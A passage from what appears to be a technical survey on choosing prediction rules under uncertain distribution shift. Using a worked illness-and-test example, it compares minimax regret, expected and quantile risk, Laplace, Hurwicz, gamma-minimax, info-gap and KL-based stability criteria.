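With all three predictors available, minimax regret selects f₂. Removing f₁, which was not selected, changes the choice to f₃. Including f₁ raises the regret of both f₂ and f₃ in environment 1, so f₃'s advantage over f₂ in environment 2 no longer affects the choice. Minimizing worst-case risk selects f₃ with or without f₁.

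In the illness example, too, whether C or the fitted rule has the lower worst-case regret depends on which predictors the oracle may use. Let k range from −0.1 to 2.1. If the oracle may use only C or (C + S)/2, whichever is better at the hospital in question, the worst-case regret is 0.625 for C and 0.655 for the fitted rule. If it may use any predictor, the worst-case regret is 0.815 for C and 0.665 for the fitted rule.

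The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection against Savage's rule. Savage compared the behaviour to that of a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. He accepted that this would be absurd for a rule meant to identify the best act, but he regarded his rule only as a rule of thumb for when probabilities are too vague to use.

A developer can reduce the problem by choosing the oracle for a practical reason. If the new hospital could later refit the model on its own patients, the best refitted model is a natural benchmark, and regret measures how much accuracy the hospital loses until it refits. If nobody will ever be able to refit the model, it is less clear why a predictor should be penalized for performing worse than an oracle that uses the value of k.

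### Small regret, large errors

A predictor's errors harm patients whether or not another predictor could have avoided them. At k = 0 the stable predictor has no regret, but its risk of 1 may be too high for medical use. Regret can help in choosing between predictors, but deciding whether to use any of them requires considering absolute risk.

Even as a way of choosing a predictor, regret can favour accuracy where errors are already small over accuracy where they are large. For k between 0 and 2, switching from C to (C + S)/2 lowers the worst-case regret from 0.8 to 0.5. The switch lowers the risk at k = 2 from 1 to 0.5, but raises it from 1 to 1.5 at k = 0, the hospital where prediction is hardest. If a squared error of 1.5 leads to missed diagnoses and a squared error of 1 does not, the switch is a mistake. Agarwal and Zhang's argument about noise does not answer this objection, because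 the extra 0.5 at k = 0 is avoidable.

One response is to set a limit on worst-case risk and minimize worst-case regret within it. With a limit of 1, the only choice is C. With a limit of 1.10, the best linear rule is approximately 0.79C + 0.24S, which has a worst-case regret of 0.20. Accepting 10% more worst-case risk therefore removes three quarters of the stable predictor's worst-case regret.

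## Averages and quantiles over uncertain shifts

Worst-case risk and worst-case regret ignore how likely each environment is. If k falls to −1 at one hospital in a million, that hospital counts as much as any other in the shift set. A developer with some idea of how often each strength occurs can state a *prior over environments*, a probability distribution over the possible shifts. The natural criterion is then *expected risk*, the average of a predictor's risk over environments, weighted by their probabilities. Expected regret leads to the same choice, as the previous section showed.

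### Expected risk in the illness example

Suppose k has mean m and standard deviation s across hospitals. The average of k² is then m² + s², so the expected risk of (C + S)/2 is

(m² + s²)/2 − 3m/2 + 3/2

while that of C stays at 1. Nothing else about the prior matters, because the risk is quadratic in k. If the prior is centred on the training strength, m = 1, the expression becomes 0.5 + s²/2, and the unstable predictor is better on average as long as s is below 1. That allows for a good deal of variation. Under a normal prior with s just below 1, the test is misleading (k < 0) at almost one hospital in six.

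For other values of m, the unstable predictor does better while s² is below 3m − 1 − m², so the threshold depends on the direction of change the developer expects. The limit on s rises to 1.12 if the developer expects the link to strengthen to 1.5, and falls to 0.5 if they expect it to weaken to 0.5. Below m = 0.38, the unstable predictor does worse even when k is known exactly.

As with bounded shifts, the choice between these two rules is too narrow. The expected risk of aC + bS is

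(1 − a − bm)² + (1 − bm)² + b²(1 + 2s²)

Setting a = 1 − bm removes the first term, and the best weight on the test is then b = m/(m² + 1 + 2s²). For m = 1 this gives:

| Standard deviation s | Best weight on S | Expected risk of the best linear rule | Expected risk of (C + S)/2 | Expected risk of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
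| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 8.50 | 1 |

At s = 1 the two original predictors tie, and 0.75C + 0.25S beats both by a quarter. As uncertainty grows, the best rule moves towards C, but the weight on S reaches zero only if m is zero, which would mean that the developer expects the test to mislead as much as it informs. Least squares would give the same rule on data pooled from many hospitals drawn from the prior, so a developer with such data can find the rule by ordinary training, without writing down a prior.

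### Priors with heavy tails

All of this assumes that k has finite variance. If its prior variance is infinite, any weight on S makes the expected risk infinite, so C is again the best linear rule.

A prior can make expected risk infinite without looking extreme. Take k = 1 + T/2, where T follows a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. Half the hospitals then have a k within 0.41 of the training value. The predictor (C + S)/2 beats C at 79% of hospitals and has a median risk of 0.56, but its expected risk is infinite because a few hospitals have enormous values of k. No realistic amount of data from ordinary hospitals would determine how heavy the tails are.

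The conclusion again depends on considering only linear rules. The capped rule from the discussion of unbounded shifts, which predicts C + 0.46 or C − 0.46 depending on the sign of S, has an expected risk of about 0.87 under this prior. If the concern is a rare, huge value of k, limiting the test's influence works better than dropping the test.

### Returning unstable features step by step

In the 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues turn expected risk into a procedure for choosing features. It starts from a linear causal model whose parameters θ, including the strengths of the unstable edges, have a prior. Each θ implies a covariance matrix for all the variables, and with mean-zero variables the covariances determine the risk of any linear rule:

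risk = variance of the outcome − 2 × covariance of the outcome and the prediction + variance of the prediction

In the illness example at k = 1, the rule (C + S)/2 gives 2 − 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 0.5, as before. The developer needs no new patients for this calculation. They draw many values of θ at random (Monte Carlo sampling), compute the risk for each and take the average.

The algorithm starts with the stable predictor's features. At each step, it adds the remaining feature that most lowers the estimated expected risk, and it stops when no remaining feature would lower that estimate.

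The researchers tried this on the example in which the outcome affects a feature X with unstable strength and the stable predictor corrects another feature for X's influence. They fitted the predictors to 10,000 simulated cases with a strength of 5. They then drew 1,000 environments from each of a series of normal priors centred on 5, with standard deviations rising from 1 to 4 in 50 increments. The unstable predictor had lower average regret than the stable one for standard deviations below about 3.1, but its largest error among the sampled environments was higher than the stable predictor's for every prior. The stepwise predictor had the same largest error as the unstable one up to a standard deviation of about 3.3.

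The result for the maximum is less informative than the one for the average. A normal prior has no largest shift, so the sampled maximum depends on the number of draws. In the illness example with s = 0.2, the unstable predictor (C + S)/2 has an expected risk of 0.52, about half that of C. But the lowest of 1,000 draws of k is typically about 0.35, where the unstable predictor's risk is 1.03, so C would still have the lower sampled maximum.

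A second limitation is that the algorithm selects features, but the calculation above shows that the weights matter just as much. If the weights come from the training environment, the only options in the illness example are C and (C + S)/2. At s = 1.1 the algorithm would return C, which has a risk of 1, although another linear rule has an expected risk of 0.77. Subbaswamy and colleagues leave the question of how best to use unstable relations to future work.

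### Minimizing a quantile of risk

A developer who supplies one hospital may care less about the average over many hospitals than about the chance that the predictor works at that one, and the two can differ a lot. At s = 1, C and (C + S)/2 have the same expected risk, but under a normal prior k falls inside the crossover interval at 68% of hospitals. The unstable predictor is better at those hospitals and much worse at some of the others. For it to be better at 90% of hospitals, s must be below about 0.48.

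Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose to optimize for probabilities of this kind directly. The developer chooses a level α between 0 and 1 and looks for the predictor with the smallest number t such that

probability that the risk in a new environment is at most t ≥ α

This t is the α-quantile of the predictor's risk across environments. With α = 0.9, a predictor with t = 0.8 has a risk of at most 0.8 in nine environments out of ten, and the criterion does not depend on how high the risk is in the tenth. At α = 1 it is the worst-case risk, except that environments with probability zero are excluded. At α = 0.5 it is the median risk, which gives the same choice as expected risk if every predictor's mean and median risk are equal. They differ in the illness example, as shown by the following values for m = s = 1 and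 a normal prior.

| Rule | Mean risk | Median risk | 75% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (C + S)/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| 0.75C + 0.25S (lowest mean) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 0.57C + 0.36S (lowest median) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.91C + 0.25S (lowest 75% quantile) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.23 |

In the last column, C is the best of all linear rules. Any rule with a positive weight b on the test has a risk above 1 wherever k is zero or negative, because its risk includes (1 − bk)² + b² and the first term is then at least 1. With s = 1, k is positive at only 84% of hospitals, so no such rule can keep its risk at or below 1 at more than 84% of them. A negative weight does far worse. C therefore has the lowest quantile among linear rules from α = 0.84 upwards. With s = 0.5, this is true only from α = 0.98.

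### Recovering the causal predictor

In practice the developer does not know the distribution of risks and has to estimate it. Eastwood and colleagues compute a candidate predictor's risk in each training environment, fit a smooth curve to these numbers and minimize the α-quantile of the curve. Smoothing lets the curve extend beyond the largest risk seen in training. If the curve is normal, the quantity to minimize is

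mean of the training risks + z × standard deviation of the training risks

where z is the α-quantile of a standard normal variable. As α approaches 1, z grows without limit, and any difference in risk between environments becomes intolerable.

The paper proves that, in this limit, the method finds the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risk in all training environments, if any exist. Under further conditions, this is the causal predictor. The outcome must be a linear function of the observed features plus noise, the allowed predictors must be linear, and the loss must be squared error. The causal predictor must also have equal risk in all training environments, and these must vary enough that any other linear predictor with equal risk in all of them has a higher risk than the causal predictor.

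The last condition can easily fail with few environments. Suppose the training hospitals have k = 1 and k = 2. The rule (C + S)/2 has a risk of 0.5 at both, so its training risks have no spread, and the method ranks it above C at every α. The estimated chance of a risk above 0.5 is zero, although the risk at k = 0 is 1.5. A third hospital with a different k solves the problem, because the risk of any rule that uses S is a parabola in k, which cannot take the same value at three points. Only rules without S then have equal risks at all three hospitals, and C is the best of those.

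Eastwood and colleagues simulated nearly the same model as the illness example, varying the noise in the test result instead of its strength. With 1,000 environments and 200,000 cases in each, the fitted weights moved towards those of the causal predictor as α increased, and the estimated quantiles were accurate. With fewer environments, the estimates were less accurate.

They also tested the method on animal photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. Compared with ordinary training, α = 0.9 reduced the 90% quantile of the loss across the new cameras from 2.73 to 1.81, and α = 0.99 reduced the largest loss from 5.25 to 3.55. Both settings also lowered the average loss from 1.31 to slightly below 1, which is unexpected because the method gives up average performance for safety. The researchers suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the new cameras may not come from the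 same distribution as the training ones, in which case α no longer has its intended meaning.

On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training environments, setting α = 0.99 raised the average loss from 0.051 to 0.053 and cut the largest loss from 16.04 to 7.16. These environments contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the largest loss may reflect a handful of difficult cases. The comparison with other methods on this dataset is unreliable because the quantiles listed for two of them are identical to those in the table for the photographs.

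### Can a few hospitals support a prior?

Most developers have data from only a few environments, which makes both averages and quantiles hard to estimate. Data from a million patients at five hospitals still contain only five values of k. With ten hospitals drawn at random, there is a 35% chance that none is in the worst tenth for a given predictor. In that case, estimates of the 90% quantile depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

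Even the standard deviation s of k is hard to estimate. Suppose five hospitals have a mean strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If strengths are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for s runs from 0.30 to 1.44, which includes 1, the value at which C and (C + S)/2 tie. With 100 hospitals, the interval would be 0.44 to 0.58. A developer who relies on the estimate of 0.5 will use 0.6C + 0.4S. If s is really 1.44, this rule has an expected risk of 1.18, and C would have been better.

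One reply is to collect better data. Eastwood and colleagues imagine selecting 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired α, and deploying the system at all American hospitals. It would then succeed with probability close to α. They concede that real environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and service providers, and that the plan would be expensive and could fail at new hospitals. But they argue that the alternatives also need assumptions, such as an unchanging mechanism for the outcome, which are hard to justify and impossible to test when nobody knows what causes the shifts.

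Another reply is to include the uncertainty about the prior in the calculation. Suppose the developer starts with standard flat priors on the mean of k and on the logarithm of its standard deviation. After n hospitals, the prediction for the next k is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five hospitals above, its standard deviation is 0.77 instead of 0.5, and the best weight on the test falls from 0.40 to 0.31. The resulting rule still has an expected risk slightly below 1 if s is 1.44. With three hospitals, the distribution has only two degrees of freedom, so its variance is infinite and C is the best linear rule. In this calculation, having few environments is itself a reason to prefer the stable predictor. But the flat priors are also a choice, and another developer could defend different ones. Methods that use a whole set of priors address this problem.

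In *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate the missing distribution from the training environments, an approach called empirical Bayes. They assume that environments differ in how common certain hidden states are, but that those states relate to the features and the outcome in the same way everywhere. Their method makes a prediction for each training environment and averages the predictions, weighting each by how plausible its environment is for the patient at hand.

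An example with two hospitals shows why the weights should depend on the patient. A hidden condition affects 20% of patients at the first hospital and 80% at the second, and a certain reading is nine times as likely with the condition as without it. The probability that a patient with this reading has the condition is 0.69 at the first hospital and 0.97 at the second. Averaging these with equal weights gives 0.83. But if the hospitals are the same size, 74% of patients with this reading come from the second, and weighting by that share gives the correct overall probability of 0.90.

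In an example of this kind, Slavutsky and colleagues prove that the error of the correctly weighted prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of environments. With equal weights, the error does not shrink to zero no matter how many environments there are. The first result is only a partial answer to the objection, because halving the error takes four times as many environments. The method is also designed for average performance over new environments and does not guarantee performance in any particular one.

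### Many small random shifts

Dominik Rothenhäusler, who co-developed anchor regression, and several co-authors have developed a different way to learn about shifts from few environments. They treat a shift as the sum of many small random changes. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) divide the possible cases into m small cells of equal probability, multiply each cell's probability by an independent random weight, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This slightly changes every part of the distribution, including the relation between features and outcome.

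The main theorem shows that such a shift acts like sampling error. If there are 400 cells and the weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the shift changes the average of any quantity by a roughly normal amount, with a standard deviation 1/√400, or 0.05, times that of the quantity. Sampling 400 patients would produce an error of about the same size, but recording more patients at the same hospital cannot reduce the error from the shift.

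The model uses one number to describe the shift in every quantity, so a developer who lacks data from many environments can estimate that number from hundreds of features at a single new hospital. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) gives the factor by which a random shift inflates the variance of differences between two places. With 4,000 patients from each hospital and the shift just described, the differences have six times the variance that sampling alone would produce. Jeong and Rothenhäusler add that the approach requires no prior, although it assumes a particular kind of randomness.

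If shifts are of this type, the case for dropping S disappears. There may be no stable relation left to rely on, since the outcome's relation to C moves as well. In the example with 400 cells, take patients with nearly the same value of C who make up a tenth of the total. Their average severity moves by about 0.16 in a typical shift. And nothing singles out the test as especially fragile. By the usual formula for sampling error in least squares, a fitted rule loses about

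number of features × unexplained variance / 400

when it moves to the new hospital. This is 1 × 1/400 for C and 2 × 0.5/400 for C and S together, or 0.0025 in both cases. The unstable predictor keeps its whole advantage, with a risk of about 0.50 against 1.00.

Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, reach a related conclusion for shifts over time. They show that a random shift causes error roughly equal to the shift's strength times the variance that the features leave unexplained. They interpret unexplained variance as the effect of unobserved causes, which can also shift, so an informative feature can reduce a predictor's exposure. The result assumes that one period's change gives no clue to the next. They had in mind problems such as predicting how asylum seekers will fare in different places, where thousands of social and economic circumstances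 change at once and no opponent chooses the changes.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler checked whether real shifts fit this model using gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors, treating each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes, they measured how the two genes vary together in each tissue. The differences between one part of the brain and other tissues were close to normally distributed, as the model predicts. They also predicted incomes in other American states from Californian data, gradually adding data from Puerto Rico. When all cases had equal weight, the added data eventually raised the error. The error stayed low with their method, which chose the weight of each source by matching the shares of some 500 occupations in the target state. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses the same model to rank possible data sources before anyone pays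 for them. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the model to shifts that build on one another over time, and acknowledges that this extension makes a strong assumption.

The pneumonia case does not fit the assumption, because an admission policy is one large change in one mechanism. We can learn little about it by averaging over thousands of small random changes. A developer can sometimes detect the difference. If k falls from 1 to −1 in the illness example, the average of C × S moves by one standard deviation, while the average of C stays the same. Under the random shift with 400 cells, a move of that size would be 20 standard deviations from the expected value.

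*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) combines the two kinds of change by multiplying a fixed, systematic factor by a random one. The systematic factor depends only on chosen features, so it can represent a hospital with older patients but not a large change in k, which alters how the test result depends on the illness.

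## Decision criteria without a single prior

Data from five hospitals are compatible with many priors over k, some of which favour the stable predictor and others the unstable one. A developer who cannot defend one prior can still treat all strengths alike, look only at the extremes, use several priors at once, or ask how large a shift a predictor tolerates. If k lies between 0 and 2, the risk of (C + S)/2 is highest at k = 0, where it is 1.5, and lowest at k = 1.5, where it is 0.375. The risk of C is always 1.

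### Equal weights

The *Laplace rule* treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them, then minimizes expected loss. If all strengths k between 0 and 2 are equally likely, k averages 1 and k² averages 4/3. The expected risk of (C + S)/2 is then 0.667, so it ranks above C under the Laplace rule. The best linear rule is 0.625C + 0.375S, with an expected risk of 0.625.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one possibility. Maskin (1979) notes that the states of the same world can be described in many ways. Suppose the developer lists only two cases, one where the test carries no information (k = 0) and one where its link to the illness is twice as strong as in training (k = 2). With equal weights, both predictors have an average risk of 1. If the developer then splits the first case by cause, for example into a faulty machine and badly stored samples, k = 0 gets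 a weight of two thirds and the average risk of (C + S)/2 rises to 1.17. Splitting the second case instead lowers it to 0.83. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which such a split reverses the Laplace rule's ranking.

Treating k as continuous doesn't remove the problem, because equal weights on one scale are unequal on another. A developer might think in proportions and give the range from 0.01 to 0.02 the same weight as the range from 1 to 2. With that weighting over k from 0.01 to 2, (C + S)/2 has an expected risk of 1.13, and C has a lower one.

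### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different rule in 1951, for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes its origin in a series of short discussion papers. For a predictor, the rule is to choose the smallest value of

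w × highest risk + (1 − w) × lowest risk

where the developer sets w, the weight on the worst case, between 0 and 1. With w = 1 this is minimax risk. The value for C is always 1, and for (C + S)/2 it is 1.5w + 0.375(1 − w), which is below 1 as long as w is below 0.556. A developer who gives the worst case slightly more weight than the best would therefore still choose the unstable predictor.

Developers can find w by asking what constant risk they would accept in place of a risk that is either 0.5 or 1.5, if they knew nothing about which it would be. Someone who would accept 1.1 has a w of 0.6 and should choose C.

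At w = ½, the best linear rule is 0.75C + 0.25S. For any w in this example, least squares gives the best linear rule when fitted to data with a share w of cases from k = 0 and the rest from k = 2. The weight therefore works like a probability here, although Hurwicz intended his criterion for people who have no probabilities to assign.

The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. If one predictor has a risk of 1.5 at one strength and 0.5 at ninety-nine others, and a second has a risk of 0.5 at that one strength and 1.5 at the rest, the rule ranks them equally.

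### A set of priors

Most developers know something about the prior but not enough to settle on a single one. They may be confident, for instance, that k averages between 0.5 and 1.5 across hospitals. They can then compute a predictor's expected risk under every prior that fits this belief and judge the predictor by the highest value. Statisticians call this criterion *gamma-minimax*, after the Greek letter that stands for the set of priors. Economists use the same idea with utility in place of loss and call it *maxmin expected utility*.

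*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) motivates maxmin expected utility with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for black in the second urn explains this, since if black were less likely than one half, red would be more likely. A set of priors can explain it if people judge each bet by its worst expected payoff. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a worst expected payoff of $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

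Gilboa and Schmeidler also show which preferences the criterion represents. The usual theory of expected utility requires that if someone prefers f to g, mixing both with the same third option h does not reverse the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h gives the same result in every state, because other options can act as a hedge. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from the second urn gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Another axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity, these axioms hold exactly when a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The theorem does not specify which set a developer should use.

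In the illness example, take all priors with a mean m between 0.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of at most s. The expected risk of (C + S)/2 is highest when m = 0.5 and the standard deviation is s:

(0.25 + s²)/2 − 0.75 + 1.5 = 0.875 + s²/2

This is below 1 only if s is below 0.5. The limit on s was 1 when the mean was fixed at 1, so not knowing the mean halves it. At s = 0.5, both predictors have a worst expected risk of 1, but the predictor 0.86C + 0.29S has a worst expected risk of 0.86.

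Another set of priors starts from equal weights but allows for error in them. Each prior in the set is a mixture of the uniform distribution on 0 to 2, with weight 1 − ε, and any distribution on the same range, with weight ε. The worst such prior puts all of ε on k = 0, so the highest expected risk of (C + S)/2 is 0.667(1 − ε) + 1.5ε. The unstable predictor is better if ε is below 0.4. At ε = 0 this criterion is the Laplace rule, and at ε = 1 it is minimax risk.

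### Fixing the acceptable loss

The developer may find it easier to say how much error is acceptable than how far k might move. Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* combines this idea with robustness. It starts from a best estimate, here k = 1, and selects the predictor whose risk stays within the acceptable limit over the widest range of k around that estimate.

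With a risk limit of 1, (C + S)/2 tolerates a fall in k of 0.618, while C tolerates any change because its risk is always exactly 1. With a limit of 0.9, C is unacceptable even in training and (C + S)/2 tolerates a fall of 0.525, so the choice between the two depends only on whether a risk of 1 is acceptable. At the 0.9 limit, 0.9C + 0.3S does better than either, tolerating a fall of 0.667, and it is also the minimax predictor for shifts of up to that size. Info-gap thus takes the acceptable loss as given and finds the size of the shift, the reverse of minimax risk for bounded shifts. With both approaches, a wide margin around k = 1 offers little assurance if the next hospital's practice is unrelated to the training hospital's.

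Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same reasoning when the developer can't say which quantity will change. Let P be the training distribution, R the loss on a case and y the average loss at which performance becomes unacceptable. The *stability* of a predictor is

I(y) = smallest D(Q‖P) among distributions Q with an average loss of at least y

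D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For example, suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and the acceptable limit is 20%. The first has an error rate of 5% for half of patients and 15% for the other half. No change in the mix of these two groups can raise its overall error rate to 20%, so its stability is infinite. The second has an error rate of 5% for 90% of patients and 55% for the rest. Its overall error rate reaches 20% when the difficult group grows from 10% to 30% of patients, a divergence of 0.15.

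To estimate stability, one does not have to search through distributions. The smallest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λR), for some number λ, so it makes cases with high losses more common. This leads to the formula

I(y) = maximum over λ of [λy − log(average of e^(λR))]

The estimator replaces the population average with the average over the n observed cases, so computing it requires a search for one number. But when the limit y is high, the estimate depends on rare, very large losses. For losses with exponential-like tails, Namkoong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like 1/√n when y is moderate and more slowly when y is large. If y is about four times the average loss, the rate can be close to n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. No other estimator can improve on these rates by more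 than logarithmic factors.

In the illness example, the measure strongly favours the unstable predictor. With y = 1.5, the stability of C is 0.05 and that of (C + S)/2 is 0.45. The smallest shift that makes C unacceptable leaves k unchanged and makes N, the part of the illness that C does not explain, more variable. The previous sections mostly assumed that this cannot happen. A fall in k to 0 has a divergence of 1, so it counts as a larger shift than the smallest one that makes either predictor unacceptable. If only k can change, the ranking reverses, because C never reaches a risk of 1.5. The developer must therefore still decide what may change, even without deciding by how much.

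Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that allowing every shift is often too conservative. In their test on American health survey data, they considered only changes in the distribution of a few core variables, such as health status and employment. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks.

| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability at a limit of 44% error |
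|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error in 2015 but deteriorated in later years, while the other two models held up. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, a feature whose distribution changed considerably. The measure identified the fragile model, but it also rated logistic regression well above the random forest, even though those two performed similarly in later years.

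### The criteria side by side

The following table applies each criterion to the example. Unless noted otherwise, k ranges from 0 to 2. The priors in the expected-risk and quantile rows have mean 1 and standard deviation s.

| Criterion | What the developer must supply | C or (C + S)/2? | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax risk | Range of k | C (1 against 1.5) | C |
| Minimax regret | Range of k and the oracle's options | (C + S)/2 (0.5 against 0.8) | 0.71C + 0.26S |
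| Expected risk | One prior | (C + S)/2 if s < 1 | 0.6C + 0.4S for s = 0.5 |
| 90% quantile of risk | One prior (here normal) and a level | (C + S)/2 if s < 0.48 | C for s = 1 |
| Laplace rule | A list of cases or a scale | (C + S)/2 (0.667 against 1) | 0.625C + 0.375S |
| Hurwicz's rule | Range of k and a weight w | (C + S)/2 if w < 0.556 | 0.75C + 0.25S for w = ½ |
| Gamma-minimax, means 0.5 to 1.5 | A set of priors | (C + S)/2 if s < 0.5 | 0.86C + 0.29S for s = 0.5 |
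| Info-gap, starting from k = 1 | Acceptable risk and a best estimate of k | C if a risk of 1 is acceptable | 0.9C + 0.3S for a limit of 0.9 |
| Stability measure, all shifts | Acceptable risk | (C + S)/2 | (C + S)/2 |

Most of these criteria give the test some weight, but less than the fitted rule does. The choice between C and (C + S)/2 is more contentious than the choice among all linear rules.

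### Requirements that no rule can meet together

One way to choose a rule is to look for one that meets every reasonable requirement. The mathematician John Milnor took this approach in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which studied criteria for such decisions through axioms. All four classic rules satisfy some of the same axioms, such as the requirement that a predictor with lower risk in every environment is better. The table shows other axioms that only some of the rules satisfy, along with a stricter requirement that Gustafsson uses.

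| Requirement | Laplace | Minimax risk | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same loss to every option in one environment does not change the ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting an environment into two identical ones does not change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
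| An option that is never worse and sometimes better ranks higher | Yes | No | No | No |

The earlier comparison with and without f₁ showed that minimax regret breaks the first requirement. Minimax risk breaks the second. Suppose there are two hospitals, k = 0 and k = 2, and hospital k = 2 records the severity of illness carelessly, which adds 1 to every predictor's risk there. With careful records, C has the lower worst-case risk, 1 against 1.5 for (C + S)/2. With careless records, C's worst-case risk rises to 2 while that of (C + S)/2 stays at 1.5, so the choice reverses even though the change affects both predictors equally. Hurwicz's rule also reverses its choice here for every w other than ½. Gamma-minimax has the same weakness because it includes minimax risk as a special case.

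Hurwicz's rule violates the coin-toss requirement because it rewards a low best-case risk. Suppose f has risks of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 in three environments, and g has risks of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A coin toss between them has expected risks of 1, 1 and 1.5. Its worst-case risk is 1.5, the same as for f and g, but its best-case risk is 1 instead of 0.5. The rule therefore ranks the toss below both f and g for any w below 1, even though the toss always selects one of them.

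Some of these requirements conflict directly. Gustafsson proves this with a pattern of outcomes like the following, restated here as risks:

| Predictor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Predictors f and g each have the same risk in environment 2 as in environment 3. If splitting an environment makes no difference, we can merge these two, which leaves f with risks of 0.5 and 1 and g with risks of 1 and 0.5. With no information about which environment is more likely, f and g are equally good. So are g and h, because swapping environments 1 and 3 turns one into the other. Hence f and h must be equally good, even though h is never worse than f and is better in environment 2.

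The same steps show why Hurwicz's rule depends only on an option's best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof that options with the same best and worst cases must be equally good if preferences are transitive, respect a weak form of dominance, and don't change when environments are split or relabelled. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) calls it troubling that these axioms become inconsistent when the dominance condition is strengthened in a natural way.

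Gustafsson concludes that the standard objection to the Laplace rule, that it depends on how one divides up the possibilities, applies to every plausible rule for decisions without probabilities. He considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but thinks this would probably produce an enormous number of states. A developer who has a prior avoids the dependence on how the possibilities are divided, because splitting a hospital type in two also splits its probability. This is a reason to use any available information about probabilities, even if it only narrows the set of priors. Logic alone does not determine which rule is best, so the choice has to depend on the circumstances.

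### What matters in a real case

Squared error may understate the cost of rare failures. Suppose k is uniform between 0 and 2 and a hospital bears an extra fixed cost whenever the predictor's risk there exceeds 1, perhaps because it must withdraw the system and review past cases. The risk of (C + S)/2 exceeds 1 over 19% of this range, while the risk of C never does. (C + S)/2 has an average advantage of 0.333 over C, but this disappears once the fixed cost exceeds about 1.75 in units of squared error per patient. Developers who can estimate such costs should include them in the loss, because a large w or a pessimistic set of priors represents them only crudely.

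Monitoring can matter more than the choice of criterion. Suppose a hospital will use the predictor on 10,000 patients and k is either 1 or 0. The unstable predictor's loss per patient is 0.5 lower than C's if k = 1 and 0.5 higher if k = 0. Without monitoring, it is better on average if the probability that k = 0 is below one half. If the hospital would notice that k = 0 and switch to C after 500 patients, using the unstable predictor would add 250 to the total loss if k = 0 and reduce it by 5,000 if k = 1. It would then be better on average unless the probability that k = 0 exceeds about 95%.

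In this example, the hospital could detect the change quickly, without waiting for outcomes. The average of C × S is 1 when k = 1 and 0 when k = 0, and with 100 patients its standard error is at most 0.2. Often no such check is available. Errors in a model of three-year mortality may take three years to appear, and some errors are irreversible. If a hospital sent asthmatic pneumonia patients home based on a model's predictions, it might not discover the problem until patients died.

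Analysts usually learn the size and direction of shifts by understanding what produces the relation. A change in hospital policy can suddenly make the time of a laboratory order uninformative, so the null environment belongs in the shift set. If a feature is a reading from an instrument that technicians calibrate against a standard, the standard limits how far the reading can drift, so a bounded range is easier to defend.

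Sometimes the predictor's own use determines the direction of the shift. In the pneumonia case, a model that sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate would remove the treatment that kept that rate low. A developer who sees this does not need a criterion for unknown shifts, because the developer expects only one environment, and the asthma rule fails there.

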